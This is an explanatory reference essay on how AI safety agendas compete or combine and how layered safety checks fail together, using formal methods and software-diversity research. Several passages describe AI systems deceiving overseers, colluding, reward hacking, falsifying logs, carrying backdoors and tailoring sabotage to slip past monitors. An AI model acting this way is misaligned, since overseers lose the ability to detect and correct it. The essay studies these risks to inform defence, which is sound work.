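*Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out the framework now called guaranteed safe AI, which consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier. Dalrymple went on to direct the best-known attempt to build such systems, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). His successor, Nora Ammann, describes the three parts in some detail in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026.

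Suppose an AI controller helps balance an electricity grid. The **world model** is a mathematical description of the grid, including its uncertainties. It takes the grid's current state and a proposed action, and outputs the possible results. The **specification** defines which results are acceptable. It might require that the controller raise the chance of a blackout by no more than one in a million compared with doing nothing. The **verifier** takes the controller, the world model, the specification and a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification in that model. It then outputs an acceptance or a rejection.

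Certificates, like the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want, can be much easier to check than to find. One classic example is the Lyapunov function. For a grid that ought to settle into a stable state *x\**, engineers look for a function *V* that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at *x\**, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. If such a function exists and some technical conditions hold, the grid must settle. Finding *V* by hand can be hopeless for a complicated system, but an AI can train a neural network to act as *V*, and a small trusted program can check that it has these properties.

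A guaranteed-safe design combines easily with debate and interpretability when its safety certificate doesn't depend on how the model proposing the actions was made. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor that watches it, and a backup controller that can take over. The certificate covers the behaviour of all three together, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the motives of the main controller, which could be an opaque neural network from the standard pipeline.

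However, the certificate is only as reliable as the world model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to assembling safety arguments, lists a match between the verified model and the real system among the qualities of good formal evidence. Critics doubt that the match can be close enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that we are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. A commenter replied that we do have a complete account of the physics that governs everyday life, and that engineers can in any case design systems to be verifiable.

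The reply about design applies well to firewalls and pump controllers, which people build and can keep simple, but much less well to a patient, whom nobody designed. Complete knowledge of particle physics would not give a doctor a usable model of how that patient will react to a new drug.

Some researchers want to certify the network itself. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) summarises a keynote, given at a June 2026 programming languages conference, on methods for certifying properties of large models, such as whether they write secure code or carry a risk of catastrophic conversations. The speaker claimed that these methods give stronger guarantees than ordinary testing. If that holds up, formal methods will do more than guard the model's surroundings, but a certificate about insecure code would not show whether the model was reporting its experiments honestly.

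### Where techniques exclude one another

The clearest exclusions arise because a model has only one training history. Iterated amplification, for example, is an oversight method that divides hard tasks among weaker AIs. According to Dung and Mai, the argument for its safety is that every ability of the final system comes from human supervision. That argument fails if the model has already learned most of its abilities from internet text. Engineers could still use iterated amplification on such a model, but they would have lost the main reason for trusting the result.

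Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, departs from the standard pipeline in another way. The system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world, another would use them to answer questions, and both would output estimates of their uncertainty. The long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch to estimate how probable each theory is given the evidence, so developers can't add the system to a finished chatbot. Dung and Mai think some integration with the standard pipeline is conceivable, but say finding out would take substantial research.

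Techniques that leave the training pipeline unchanged are much easier to combine. Representation engineering, for example, is applied to a model that has already been trained. Dung and Mai also consider human feedback, weak-to-strong training (in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor) and AI feedback largely compatible with one another and with the pipeline. In AI feedback, a model scores answers against a written set of principles, and these scores can replace or supplement human ratings.

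Debate is a disputed case. Dung and Mai group it with iterated amplification, among the methods that assume a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Buhl and colleagues instead use debate to fine-tune a pretrained language model, which fits the standard pipeline. Both can be right, because they have different versions of debate in mind. Using debate to shape everything a model can do would require a new training recipe, but using it to supply better rewards late in training would not. The later use looks much more practical, and Buhl and colleagues ask for exploration guarantees to address part of what it gives up.

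*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA, the US defence research agency, thinks the usual approach of adding automated reasoning to a language model gives weak assurance. The agency's CLARA programme invites researchers to integrate logical reasoning and machine learning tightly from the start. Automated reasoning can be added to an existing model as another layer, but a tightly integrated system is an alternative to that model.

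These exclusions apply to a single model, not to a whole project. A project that could pay for two large training runs could train one model in the standard way and a Scientist AI beside it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents, however those agents were built. A Scientist AI could then check a main system built by the standard pipeline, though the two approaches would still be rivals for building that system.

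### Agendas compete within a role and combine across roles

These cases suggest that, in general, **alignment agendas compete when they fill the same role and can be combined when they fill different ones.** A role is a job at some point in a model's development or use, with a definite input and output. If two techniques would produce the same output at the same point, the developer has to choose between them or find a way to merge them. If one technique can use the other's output, or if the two act on different things, the developer can keep both.

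| Role | Takes in | Gives out | Room for several techniques on one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Data and computing power | A network with certain abilities | No |
| Scoring answers in training | Answers and judgements of them | A reward | Only if they share out the questions or merge their scores |
| Inspecting the network | Internal activity and labelled examples | Evidence about the model | Yes |
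| Steering the network in use | Internal activity and a known direction | Changed behaviour | Usually, if the changes don't disturb one another |
| Limiting actions | A proposed action and a specification | Permission or refusal | Yes |

The last column shows how strongly the agendas compete. Only one training recipe can produce a given model, so choosing one rules out the others for that model. Two scoring methods can divide the work, with human raters handling easy questions and debate the hard ones, but if both score the same answer, training still needs a single score. Two detectors can monitor the same network without interfering with each other. They compete only for money and staff, so nothing technical forces a manager to drop the weaker one.

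An agenda's role can also change. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple pointed out that AI companies could use proof-checking as feedback in training. To satisfy a proof checker, a model has to show that its code is correct in every case, which makes reward hacking much harder. Formal methods used this way do the same job as debate and compete with it, but only for questions that can be stated mathematically.

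Moving a technique to a new role can also destroy its value in the old one. Suppose the developer of the research assistant has a good detector for dishonest reports and starts rewarding the model for scoring well on it. Training may make the model more honest, or it may produce dishonest reports that the detector misses. The developer gains a training signal but can no longer count on the detector to check the model's reports, so the detector now fills only one of two roles that looked complementary.

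Under this rule, a manager therefore has to ask what job each technique would do on the model, since interpretability, scalable oversight and formal methods don't divide neatly into complementary and competing agendas. Testing debate against a verified sandbox would be pointless because neither could replace the other. It makes sense to compare two debate protocols, or to compare debate with AI feedback for scoring research reports.

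### The present state of formal methods

ARIA's programme began in 2024 as something close to a rival bet. It originally aimed to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA's *Funded projects* puts its total backing at £59m.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the competition for a team to do the programme's machine-learning work. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the skills the team was supposed to develop would probably emerge without it. He had come to think that, more likely than not, he would select no team. ARIA moved the £18m for that work into mathematical tools that fleets of AI agents can use.

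Ammann also says the programme changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. DARPA's HACMS programme had already tried verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attack by testers. ARIA has not given up its larger ambitions, but for now its work looks much more like a source of safety layers to use alongside other approaches than a replacement for them.

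Machine-written proofs have advanced very quickly. Many use Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about part of the Move programming language that took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. In September 2026 DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, announced that AI agents had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reviewed. The agents failed at first because they lost track of their work and duplicated one another's, and they succeeded only with a shared platform that recorded which results depended on which.

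In November Google DeepMind used the same sort of method to verify central parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work, done with DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system, took four weeks, while such tasks have historically taken expert teams years, and covered the compiled code as well as the design. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the software, and both times the system proved the faulty version insecure.

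This greatly weakens an old objection to formal methods, that proofs about real software take too much labour. The cost is still uncertain, however. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind could build on earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation and has not disclosed what the project cost.

The objection about specifications has hardly changed. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the Signal proof runs to about 6.5 million lines but rests on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to take on trust. Those lines are only 0.4% of the total, which greatly reduces what people need to read, but an error there would do the most damage because the checker would still accept a proof of the wrong thing. The proof also assumes that some basic cryptographic functions are secure, and Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait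 prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that it leaves out group conversations and the rest of the app.

AI also helped write the specifications, though human experts reviewed every one. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told *Wired* that his team does not want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs, because it would then be taking exams it had written for itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, supports his concern. It found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal requirements, the results are usually well formed but often don't match what the person meant.

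Signal was also a favourable case because cryptographers have spent decades defining what it means for a message to be confidential. Nobody has a comparable definition of an honest research report. Better provers will not produce one, although they may give people more time to look for it.

For AI agents, the same survey found that the most mature use of formal methods is run-time monitoring, in which a program checks each action against a rule before it goes ahead. It is the only approach in the survey that developers have demonstrably put into production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time, so a rule that blocks any payment above £500 could still let an agent empty an account in payments of £499. In one study the survey describes, monitors intercepted most individually unsafe actions, but the agents did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

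The strongest case for formal methods today is in the systems around a model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proofs could secure substantial parts, but not all, of the infrastructure that AI agents might try to exploit. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings for running powerful models in which formally verified protocols and one-way data links protect the model's weights from theft. Such a link could stop the research assistant from sending out anything in a forbidden format. But it would let through a sabotaged experiment in a permitted format, so the developer would have to rely on debate or an audit to catch the sabotage.

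## When do several imperfect methods add up to a safe system?

How much protection several methods give together depends first on how many of them have to work. A one-way data link guards against theft and a debate method guards against sabotage, so a laboratory that fears both needs both methods to work. If a debate method and an honesty detector are both used to detect sabotaged reports, the laboratory may need only one of them to succeed.

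### Three ways to combine three agendas

Suppose a project funds three agendas, each with a 0.9 chance of producing a method that works, and the success of one doesn't change the others' chances. The agendas are then statistically independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

If any one method is enough and the project uses all three, the project fails only when all three methods fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the chance of success is 0.999.

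If the project keeps only one method, its chance of success depends on how it chooses. A perfect selection test finds a working method whenever there is one, so the project again fails only when all three are useless, and it succeeds with probability 0.999. A random choice succeeds with probability 0.9, which is no better than funding a single agenda from the start. Most real tests would fall between the two. If a test were equally likely to be perfect or no better than a random choice, the project would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.95.

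If all three methods must work, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The project has no defense in depth, because each method guards against a danger that the others don't address. If the project discovers a fourth danger that needs a fourth, equally reliable method, its chance of success falls to 0.656.

Using all three methods gives the project a 0.999 chance of success only if a single alarm is enough to stop the model. This rule also increases false alarms. If each method independently flags 5% of harmless work, at least one of them will flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note the same trade-off in safety systems where either of two channels can shut a reactor down. The second channel makes a missed shutdown less likely but can make a needless one more likely. Staff tired of needless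 stops may start waiting for a second alarm before they act. The project then needs two of its three methods to work, and its chance of success drops to 0.972.

### Doubt about a method, and misses that vary by occasion

So far, 0.1 has been the chance that a method does not work at all. People also use a figure like 10% for a method that works in general but misses one dangerous event in ten. The distinction matters a great deal over a thousand events, though not for a single one.

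If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous events, and misses are independent across layers and events, all three will miss a given event with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Over 1,000 events, the chance that the layers stop all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Bringing that below 1% would require cutting joint misses to about one event in 100,000, which would take five such layers.

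Now suppose that each method either always works or never works, with a 10% chance that it never works. The chance that all three are useless is still 0.1%. But if even one works, it stops every event, so the chance of a miss stays at 0.1% whether the project faces ten events or a million.

Both projects average about one miss per 1,000 events, but the second has a 0.1% chance of missing all 1,000 and otherwise misses none. If a single miss could be fatal, the second project is far safer. If people can recover from an occasional miss, the first may be better off, because its team will see layers fail one at a time and can repair them, whereas the second has no protection at all if it is unlucky.

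If a method either always works or never works, one test with a planted danger would show which. Doubt about whether such a method works lasts only where nobody can run that test, as with methods meant for systems more capable than any that exist.

Littlewood and Rushby make a related distinction between uncertainty "in the world" and uncertainty "about the world". Even if we know that a coin is fair, we cannot predict the next toss. If the coin might be bent, we are also unsure how often it lands heads, and we can reduce that doubt by tossing it many times. Similarly, a project could know a layer's miss rate exactly without knowing which event the layer will miss next. If the project is unsure of the rate, research can reduce that doubt.

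Most methods probably lie between the two extremes. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) considers hardware components that vary in quality. A component that has failed once is probably one of the weak ones, so it is more likely than average to fail again. By the same reasoning, a project should trust a layer less each time it misses a problem, even if staff fix the damage.

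### When layers share a cause

All these figures depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that the three layers each miss 10% of dangerous events, but a fifth of each layer's misses have the same cause. For example, all three might read the same activity log, which the model sometimes falsifies.

The shared cause defeats all three layers in 2% of events. In the other 98%, each layer misses independently at some rate *q*. To keep each layer's total at 10%, we need 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* = 0.0816. The chance that all three miss an event is then:

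0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ = 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205

So about 2.05% of events get through instead of 0.1%. Over 1,000 events, the project should expect about 20 misses instead of one, although no individual layer has become worse.

Almost all of that 2.05% comes from the shared cause, so a fourth layer that reads the same log would only reduce it to 2.00%. Halving the probability of the shared cause, with each layer still missing 10% in total, would reduce it to about 1.07%. A second, separate log would therefore help such a project far more than another detector.

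Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. Littlewood reports that the data on it are scanty, with values from 0.07 to 0.4, mostly for hardware. Over that range, three layers that each miss 10% of events would together miss between about 0.8% and 4%. Nobody has shown that alignment techniques fall inside the range, and layers built on one model by one company could well share a larger fraction of their failures.

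Littlewood also doubts that the shared fraction stays constant when engineers improve the components. Suppose the project halves the misses that belong to each layer alone and leaves the log unchanged. Each layer now misses 6% of events instead of 10%, but the three together still miss 2.01%, because almost all of those misses come from the log. The shared fraction has risen from a fifth to a third.

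Shared causes can also affect whether agendas work at all. For example, all three agendas might depend on the same wrong assumption about how developers will train future systems. The table applies the calculation to these agendas, each still with a 90% chance of working.

| Arrangement | Independent | A fifth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All used, any one enough | 99.9% | 97.9% | 90% |
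| One kept, perfect test | 99.9% | 97.9% | 90% |
| One kept, blind choice | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All necessary | 72.9% | 75.9% | 90% |

Shared causes of failure reduce the value of layering and of a perfect selection test by the same amount, because neither helps when every method fails. But if all three methods are necessary, shared causes raise the chance of success. The project then fails whenever any method fails, which happens less often if the methods tend to fail together.

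### Events that are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled systems that run several versions of one program in the hope that a correct version will make up for a faulty one. Even when separate teams write the versions independently, the versions in the model tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the result to teams that use different methods.

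The argument is short, and it applies to safety layers as well as to programs:

1. For a particular dangerous event *x*, let *a(x)* be the chance that layer A misses it and *b(x)* the chance that layer B does.
2. Assume that, for this particular event, the two misses are independent. Both layers miss it with probability *a(x) · b(x)*.
3. Nobody knows which event will come next, so take the average over all events, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for this average, the chance that both layers miss is E[*ab*].
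4. The covariance of *a* and *b* measures whether they tend to be high on the same events. Its definition is the average of (*a* − E[*a*])(*b* − E[*b*]), which multiplies out to E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*].
5. Rearranging gives the general result: **E[*ab*] = E[*a*] · E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).**

Expected joint failure is therefore the product of the two average failure rates plus a covariance. In Eckhardt and Lee's case, both versions come from the same kind of process, so *a* and *b* are the same function and the covariance becomes a variance. A variance is never negative, so multiplying the averages underestimates how often both versions fail together, unless every event is equally hard.

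Suppose that 90% of dangerous events are ordinary, such as a report with an invented figure, and 10% are subtle sabotage. Each layer misses 5% of the ordinary events and 55% of the sabotage, so one layer alone misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10% of events. Two layers together miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give 1%. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance. Three layers together miss about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% under independence.

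An event that the first layer misses is probably a hard one to catch, so the second layer misses 32.5% of those events, compared with 10% of all events. A developer that plans to rely on the second layer as a backup needs to know the 32.5% figure, but an ordinary test of the layer would give only the 10% figure.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a more extreme example, which they admit is contrived. Every program a team might write handles the same 99% of demands correctly, so all failures fall within the remaining 1%. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands, and a pair fails together on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates would give about 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of more than 100. The second program still helps, but it fails in about 64% of the cases where the first fails.

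Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, explore why difficulty might vary in this way by imagining a list of possible faults, each with a chance *p* of being present in a given version and a chance *q* that an event will trigger it. A fault adds *p · q* to the average failure rate of one version and *p² · q* to that of a pair. Suppose there is a 30% chance that any given detector has a blind spot for sabotage hidden in test files, and that 1% of dangerous events are of that kind. Because of the blind spot, one detector will miss 0.3% of dangerous events on average, and a pair will miss 0.09%. If almost everyone who builds a detector makes the same mistake, so that *p* is 0.9, adding a second detector reduces the misses only from 0.9% to 0.81%. The model combines both kinds of uncertainty, since *p* describes doubt about the detector and *q* describes chance from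 one event to the next.

Popov and Strigini admit that their assumptions, including that teams make mistakes independently of one another, are not literally true. They defend the model as an approximation that is easier to check than the intuitions people usually rely on.

All these averages also depend on which events occur. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that engineers cannot test it in one environment and use the result to predict its reliability in another. A model that deliberately worked against its overseers would change the environment. In the example with subtle sabotage, it would skip the ordinary attempts and make only the ones that are hard to catch. The three layers would then miss 0.55³, or about 17% of events, ten times the earlier share.

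### How deliberate diversity can help

Covariance can also be negative. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of dangerous event. Layer A misses 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, while layer B misses 2% of the first and 18% of the second. Each layer misses 10% on average, but together they miss 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36% of each kind. This is lower than the 1% that independence would give, because each layer does best on the kind of event that the other misses most.

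Littlewood and Miller called trying to produce this pattern "forced diversity". A manager makes separate teams use different programming languages or testing methods, instead of just hoping that they will make different mistakes. Even if the covariance stays positive, two versions made in different ways should do better together than two made in the same way, provided the methods are equally good.

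*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the mathematics to different checks on one program, which is closer to running several audits on one AI model. It used an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested what it did.

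In the second program, readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and testers missed 49.3%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%, but the fault-by-fault results gave 17.9%. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and others showed the reverse pattern. Two readers together would have missed 25.3%, even though readers did better than testers individually.

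In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the pair missed 19.9% of the faults instead of the 19.4% expected under independence. The same people had checked both programs in the same ways, so covariance depends on the faults as well as on the methods. The sample was small and the faults were planted, so the change of sign between the programs matters more than the exact figures.

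Diversity does not always make up for using the weaker method, because the result also depends on how common each kind of fault is. The readers missed 70% of the faults that involved one type of track label, compared with 29% for the testers, but did better than the testers on the rest. The researchers estimated that if half the faults in a new program were of that type, two testers would miss 19.2% and a mixed pair 19.4%, despite a negative covariance. This estimate somewhat favors the two testers because it ignores differences between faults of the same type.

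Picking the two methods with the best individual scores can be a mistake, because they may miss the same events. Two methods that miss the same 10% of events give less protection than two that each miss 15%, if only 2% of events are missed by both.

Littlewood and Miller found that when one success is enough and the methods are equally good, a project should use every available method and spread its effort as evenly as possible. With five checks to run and three methods to choose from, it should use two methods twice and the third once, rather than using one of them three times. They found no such rule for systems in which two out of three checks must succeed, where diverse methods can even do worse than using the same method three times. This is another reason to be careful about waiting for a second alarm before acting.

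### What each framing has to know

For downselection, a project needs a test that never picks a useless method when a working one is available. The test doesn't have to rank every candidate correctly, but its result has to hold for the system the project will eventually use, not just for today's models.

For layering, the project needs to know how often the layers fail together. Littlewood and Rushby stress that individual failure rates are not enough for this, even if the assessors know them exactly. (They argue that a very simple, thoroughly verified channel can be an exception, if the claim is that it never fails at all.)

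A project could measure joint failure by testing the whole stack, but this takes many tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculate in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* that engineers need 4,603 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 times. By the same formula, 44 would be enough to show that one layer fails less than once in 10 times. Running 44 tests on each of three layers and multiplying the failure rates would take far fewer tests, but only because it assumes that the layers fail independently.

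The full test is possible for some systems. Engineers ran about 46,000 tests on the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. They could describe the demands a reactor makes using temperatures, pressures and flow rates. People testing an AI system have to guess what forms of sabotage a more capable model might attempt, and even 46,000 tests would provide little evidence about forms they had not thought of.

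It takes less work to test the second layer only on the events that the first has missed. If testers plant 1,000 dangers and the first layer misses 100, they can run the second layer on just those 100. If it misses about 10, the two layers' failures look independent, while 30 or 40 misses would show a serious overlap. The test is still only as good as the planted dangers, but it measures how often the backup fails when it is needed.

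Without this kind of evidence, a project with three layers that each miss 10% can conclude only that together they miss between 0% and 10%. If it has to plan for the worst case, it must assume that the three layers catch no more than one would, just as a project that chooses blindly among three agendas does no better than if it had funded only one.

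## Do interpretability, scalable oversight and formal methods fail for the same reasons?

No published experiment seems to have tested a debate method, an interpretability probe and a mathematical proof against the same dangers and measured how often all three fail. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from an analysis of the conditions that would defeat each technique and from experiments on computer programs and language models that people hoped would make different mistakes. This evidence suggests that the three agendas share fewer weaknesses with one another than developers' current training methods do. But all three share one weakness, which is that people are unsure what to ask for.

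### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compare techniques by their failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. Some failure modes are specific to one family. If people turned out to find falsehoods as easy to defend as truths, for example, debate would be in trouble but other techniques would not. Dung and Mai concentrate on general failure modes, because these could defeat several very different layers at once. They chose seven:

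1. Safety tax: safety costs money or performance, and developers will not pay. A rule that nobody may build anything better than the AI of 2010 would be safe, but nobody would follow it.
2. Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
3. Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
4. Collusion: AIs that are supposed to check one another cooperate against their overseers.
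5. Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task spreads to everything else. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas.
6. Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
7. Bad generalisation: the model behaves well in situations like those in its training and dangerously elsewhere.

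Dung and Mai then used published results and their own reasoning to judge whether each condition could defeat each technique. In the table, "yes" means it could.

| | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
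| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are easy to justify. Human feedback gets a "no" for collusion because people give the ratings, so there is no second AI to collude with. AI feedback gets a "yes" because one AI rates another's work. Others need more argument. Debate, for example, is meant to work on systems more capable than people, but a person still picks the winner. Dung and Mai point out that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format, and they expect that people would be in the gorillas' position once AI systems reached some level of capability.

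Representation engineering does well on emergent misalignment because researchers have traced the problem to internal patterns that correspond to "evil" personas, which a model learns in pretraining. Engineers might be able to find such a pattern and suppress it. Iterated amplification avoids the problem by not using pretraining, but it has a high safety tax because a person has to split up every task.

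### Which techniques overlap

By this count, the methods that are easiest to adopt are nearly a single layer. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes, and human feedback shares five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the fact that all three methods use the standard training pipeline and depend on work being easier to evaluate than to do.

Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that fits this part of the table. Hubinger's team gave a model a "backdoor", so that it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. They then trained the model using human feedback, examples of good behaviour and deliberately difficult inputs. All three together could fail to remove the backdoor.

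Adding debate to human feedback may deal with early deception, but it helps less than it might seem to because the two techniques still share four failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai see this pair as a large opportunity and want much more research on fitting debate into the standard pipeline. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes, but the pair would suit only a developer willing to accept a less capable system, because Scientist AI's one definite failure mode is the safety tax. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects could accept this more easily than companies that fear falling behind. The same would apply to a unified AGI project.

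The table covers only techniques that make a model safe through its training or design. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and other controls on a finished system, although they expect these controls to be valuable layers because they work so differently from the techniques in the table. The table therefore omits much of what OpenAI counts as its layers.

### How firm the entries are

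The entries are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. In three places the table also disagrees with the text around it:

- **Iterated amplification.** The table clears it of early deception and collusion, but the text warns that AIs working on different parts of a task might deceive people or collude. On that reading it has four failure modes instead of two, and it shares two with debate instead of one.
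- **Representation engineering.** The table and the paragraph about the technique both list bad generalisation. The closing discussion does not, and if the discussion is right, debate and representation engineering share nothing.
- **Scientist AI.** The text concludes that capability jumps are a failure mode, while the table has them as unclear.

All three disagreements were in Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint and remain in the version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

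A more serious doubt concerns debate's "no" for early deception. The entry rests on mathematical results in which honest strategies win, and Dung and Mai say that debate can uncover deception "if successful". But a model that was already deceptive before debate training might hold back its best arguments, and nobody can yet rule out this kind of exploration hacking. If the entry became a "yes", debate would share both of representation engineering's failure modes and so could not compensate for either, though representation engineering would still compensate for several of debate's weaknesses.

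Representation engineering's "no" for hard evaluation is also doubtful, because auditors' labels are least reliable on work that people can't check. If both entries were changed, the pair would share three failure modes instead of one. That is still fewer than human feedback and AI feedback share, but the opportunity would look much smaller.

Counting shared failure modes also treats them as equally likely. Suppose one pair of techniques shares five failure conditions, each with a 0.1% chance of arising, and another pair shares one condition with a 20% chance. If a shared condition always makes both techniques fail, the first pair fails together about 0.5% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Bad generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, so its likelihood matters more to a combined defence than that of most other failure modes, but nobody knows how likely it is.

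### A row for formal methods

Dung and Mai do not include a row for formal verification. The entries below are this reference's own analysis. They apply Dung and Mai's definitions to proofs that a gate, sandbox or firewall limits what a model can do, and to proofs that an entire AI system is safe.

| Failure mode | Proved limit on actions | Proof about a whole AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | Unclear | Yes |
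| Capability jumps | Unclear | Unclear |
| Early deception | No | No |
| Collusion | No | No |
| Emergent misalignment | No | No |
| Hard evaluation | Unclear | Yes |
| Bad generalisation | No | No |

The answer in those four rows is "no" because a proved limit holds regardless of the model's motives and how it acquired them, as with Ammann's certified controllers. Bad generalisation does not weaken the limit either, because the proof covers every situation in the mathematical description.

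It is unclear whether formal methods would fail after a capability jump, because a much more capable system might find effects that the engineers left out of that description. The size of the safety tax depends on the job. AI has made proofs about small components much easier to produce, but tight limits can make a model less useful, and Dung and Mai note that a provably safe system might perform too poorly for anyone to use it. Whether evaluation problems would make formal methods fail depends on the specification, because people can judge whether a rule about deleting backup files is specified correctly but can't do the same for a rule against causing harm.

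According to the table, a proved limit shares no failure modes with representation engineering. It may share three with debate, but none is certain. Formal methods therefore look like an excellent complement to both of the other agendas, but partly because the table has no column for their most important weakness, which is that a specification can leave something out.

That weakness affects every agenda that relies on people to recognise good behaviour, not only formal methods. Suppose everyone at a laboratory thinks it normal to leave failed experiments out of a report. The judges of a debate will reward reports that omit them, the auditors will label such reports as honest, and the engineers will write a specification that allows them. The three techniques have little in common technically, but all of them will pass the same misleading report. An eighth column in Dung and Mai's table, for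 mistakes about what people should want from the system, would have a "yes" for interpretability, scalable oversight and formal methods.

### Programs that separate people wrote

Software experiments suggest how much harm shared misunderstandings can do. In the 1980s engineers had high hopes for N-version programming, the practice Eckhardt and Lee modelled, combined with a majority vote among the versions. Some advocates thought voting would make the quality of each version less important, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

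Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with a well-tested reference program's.

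Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, nearly ten times as often, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. Roughly half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Separating the students had not helped much, since programs from the two universities shared failures. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

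More than one student made the same geometry mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, but it has to allow for both 0 and 180 degrees, and these students forgot 180. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Four students made the same wrong assumption about comparing angles, but this caused joint failures on only eight tests. Two layers can therefore have the same flaw and still rarely fail together, which is another reason not to read a count of shared failure modes as the probability of joint failure.

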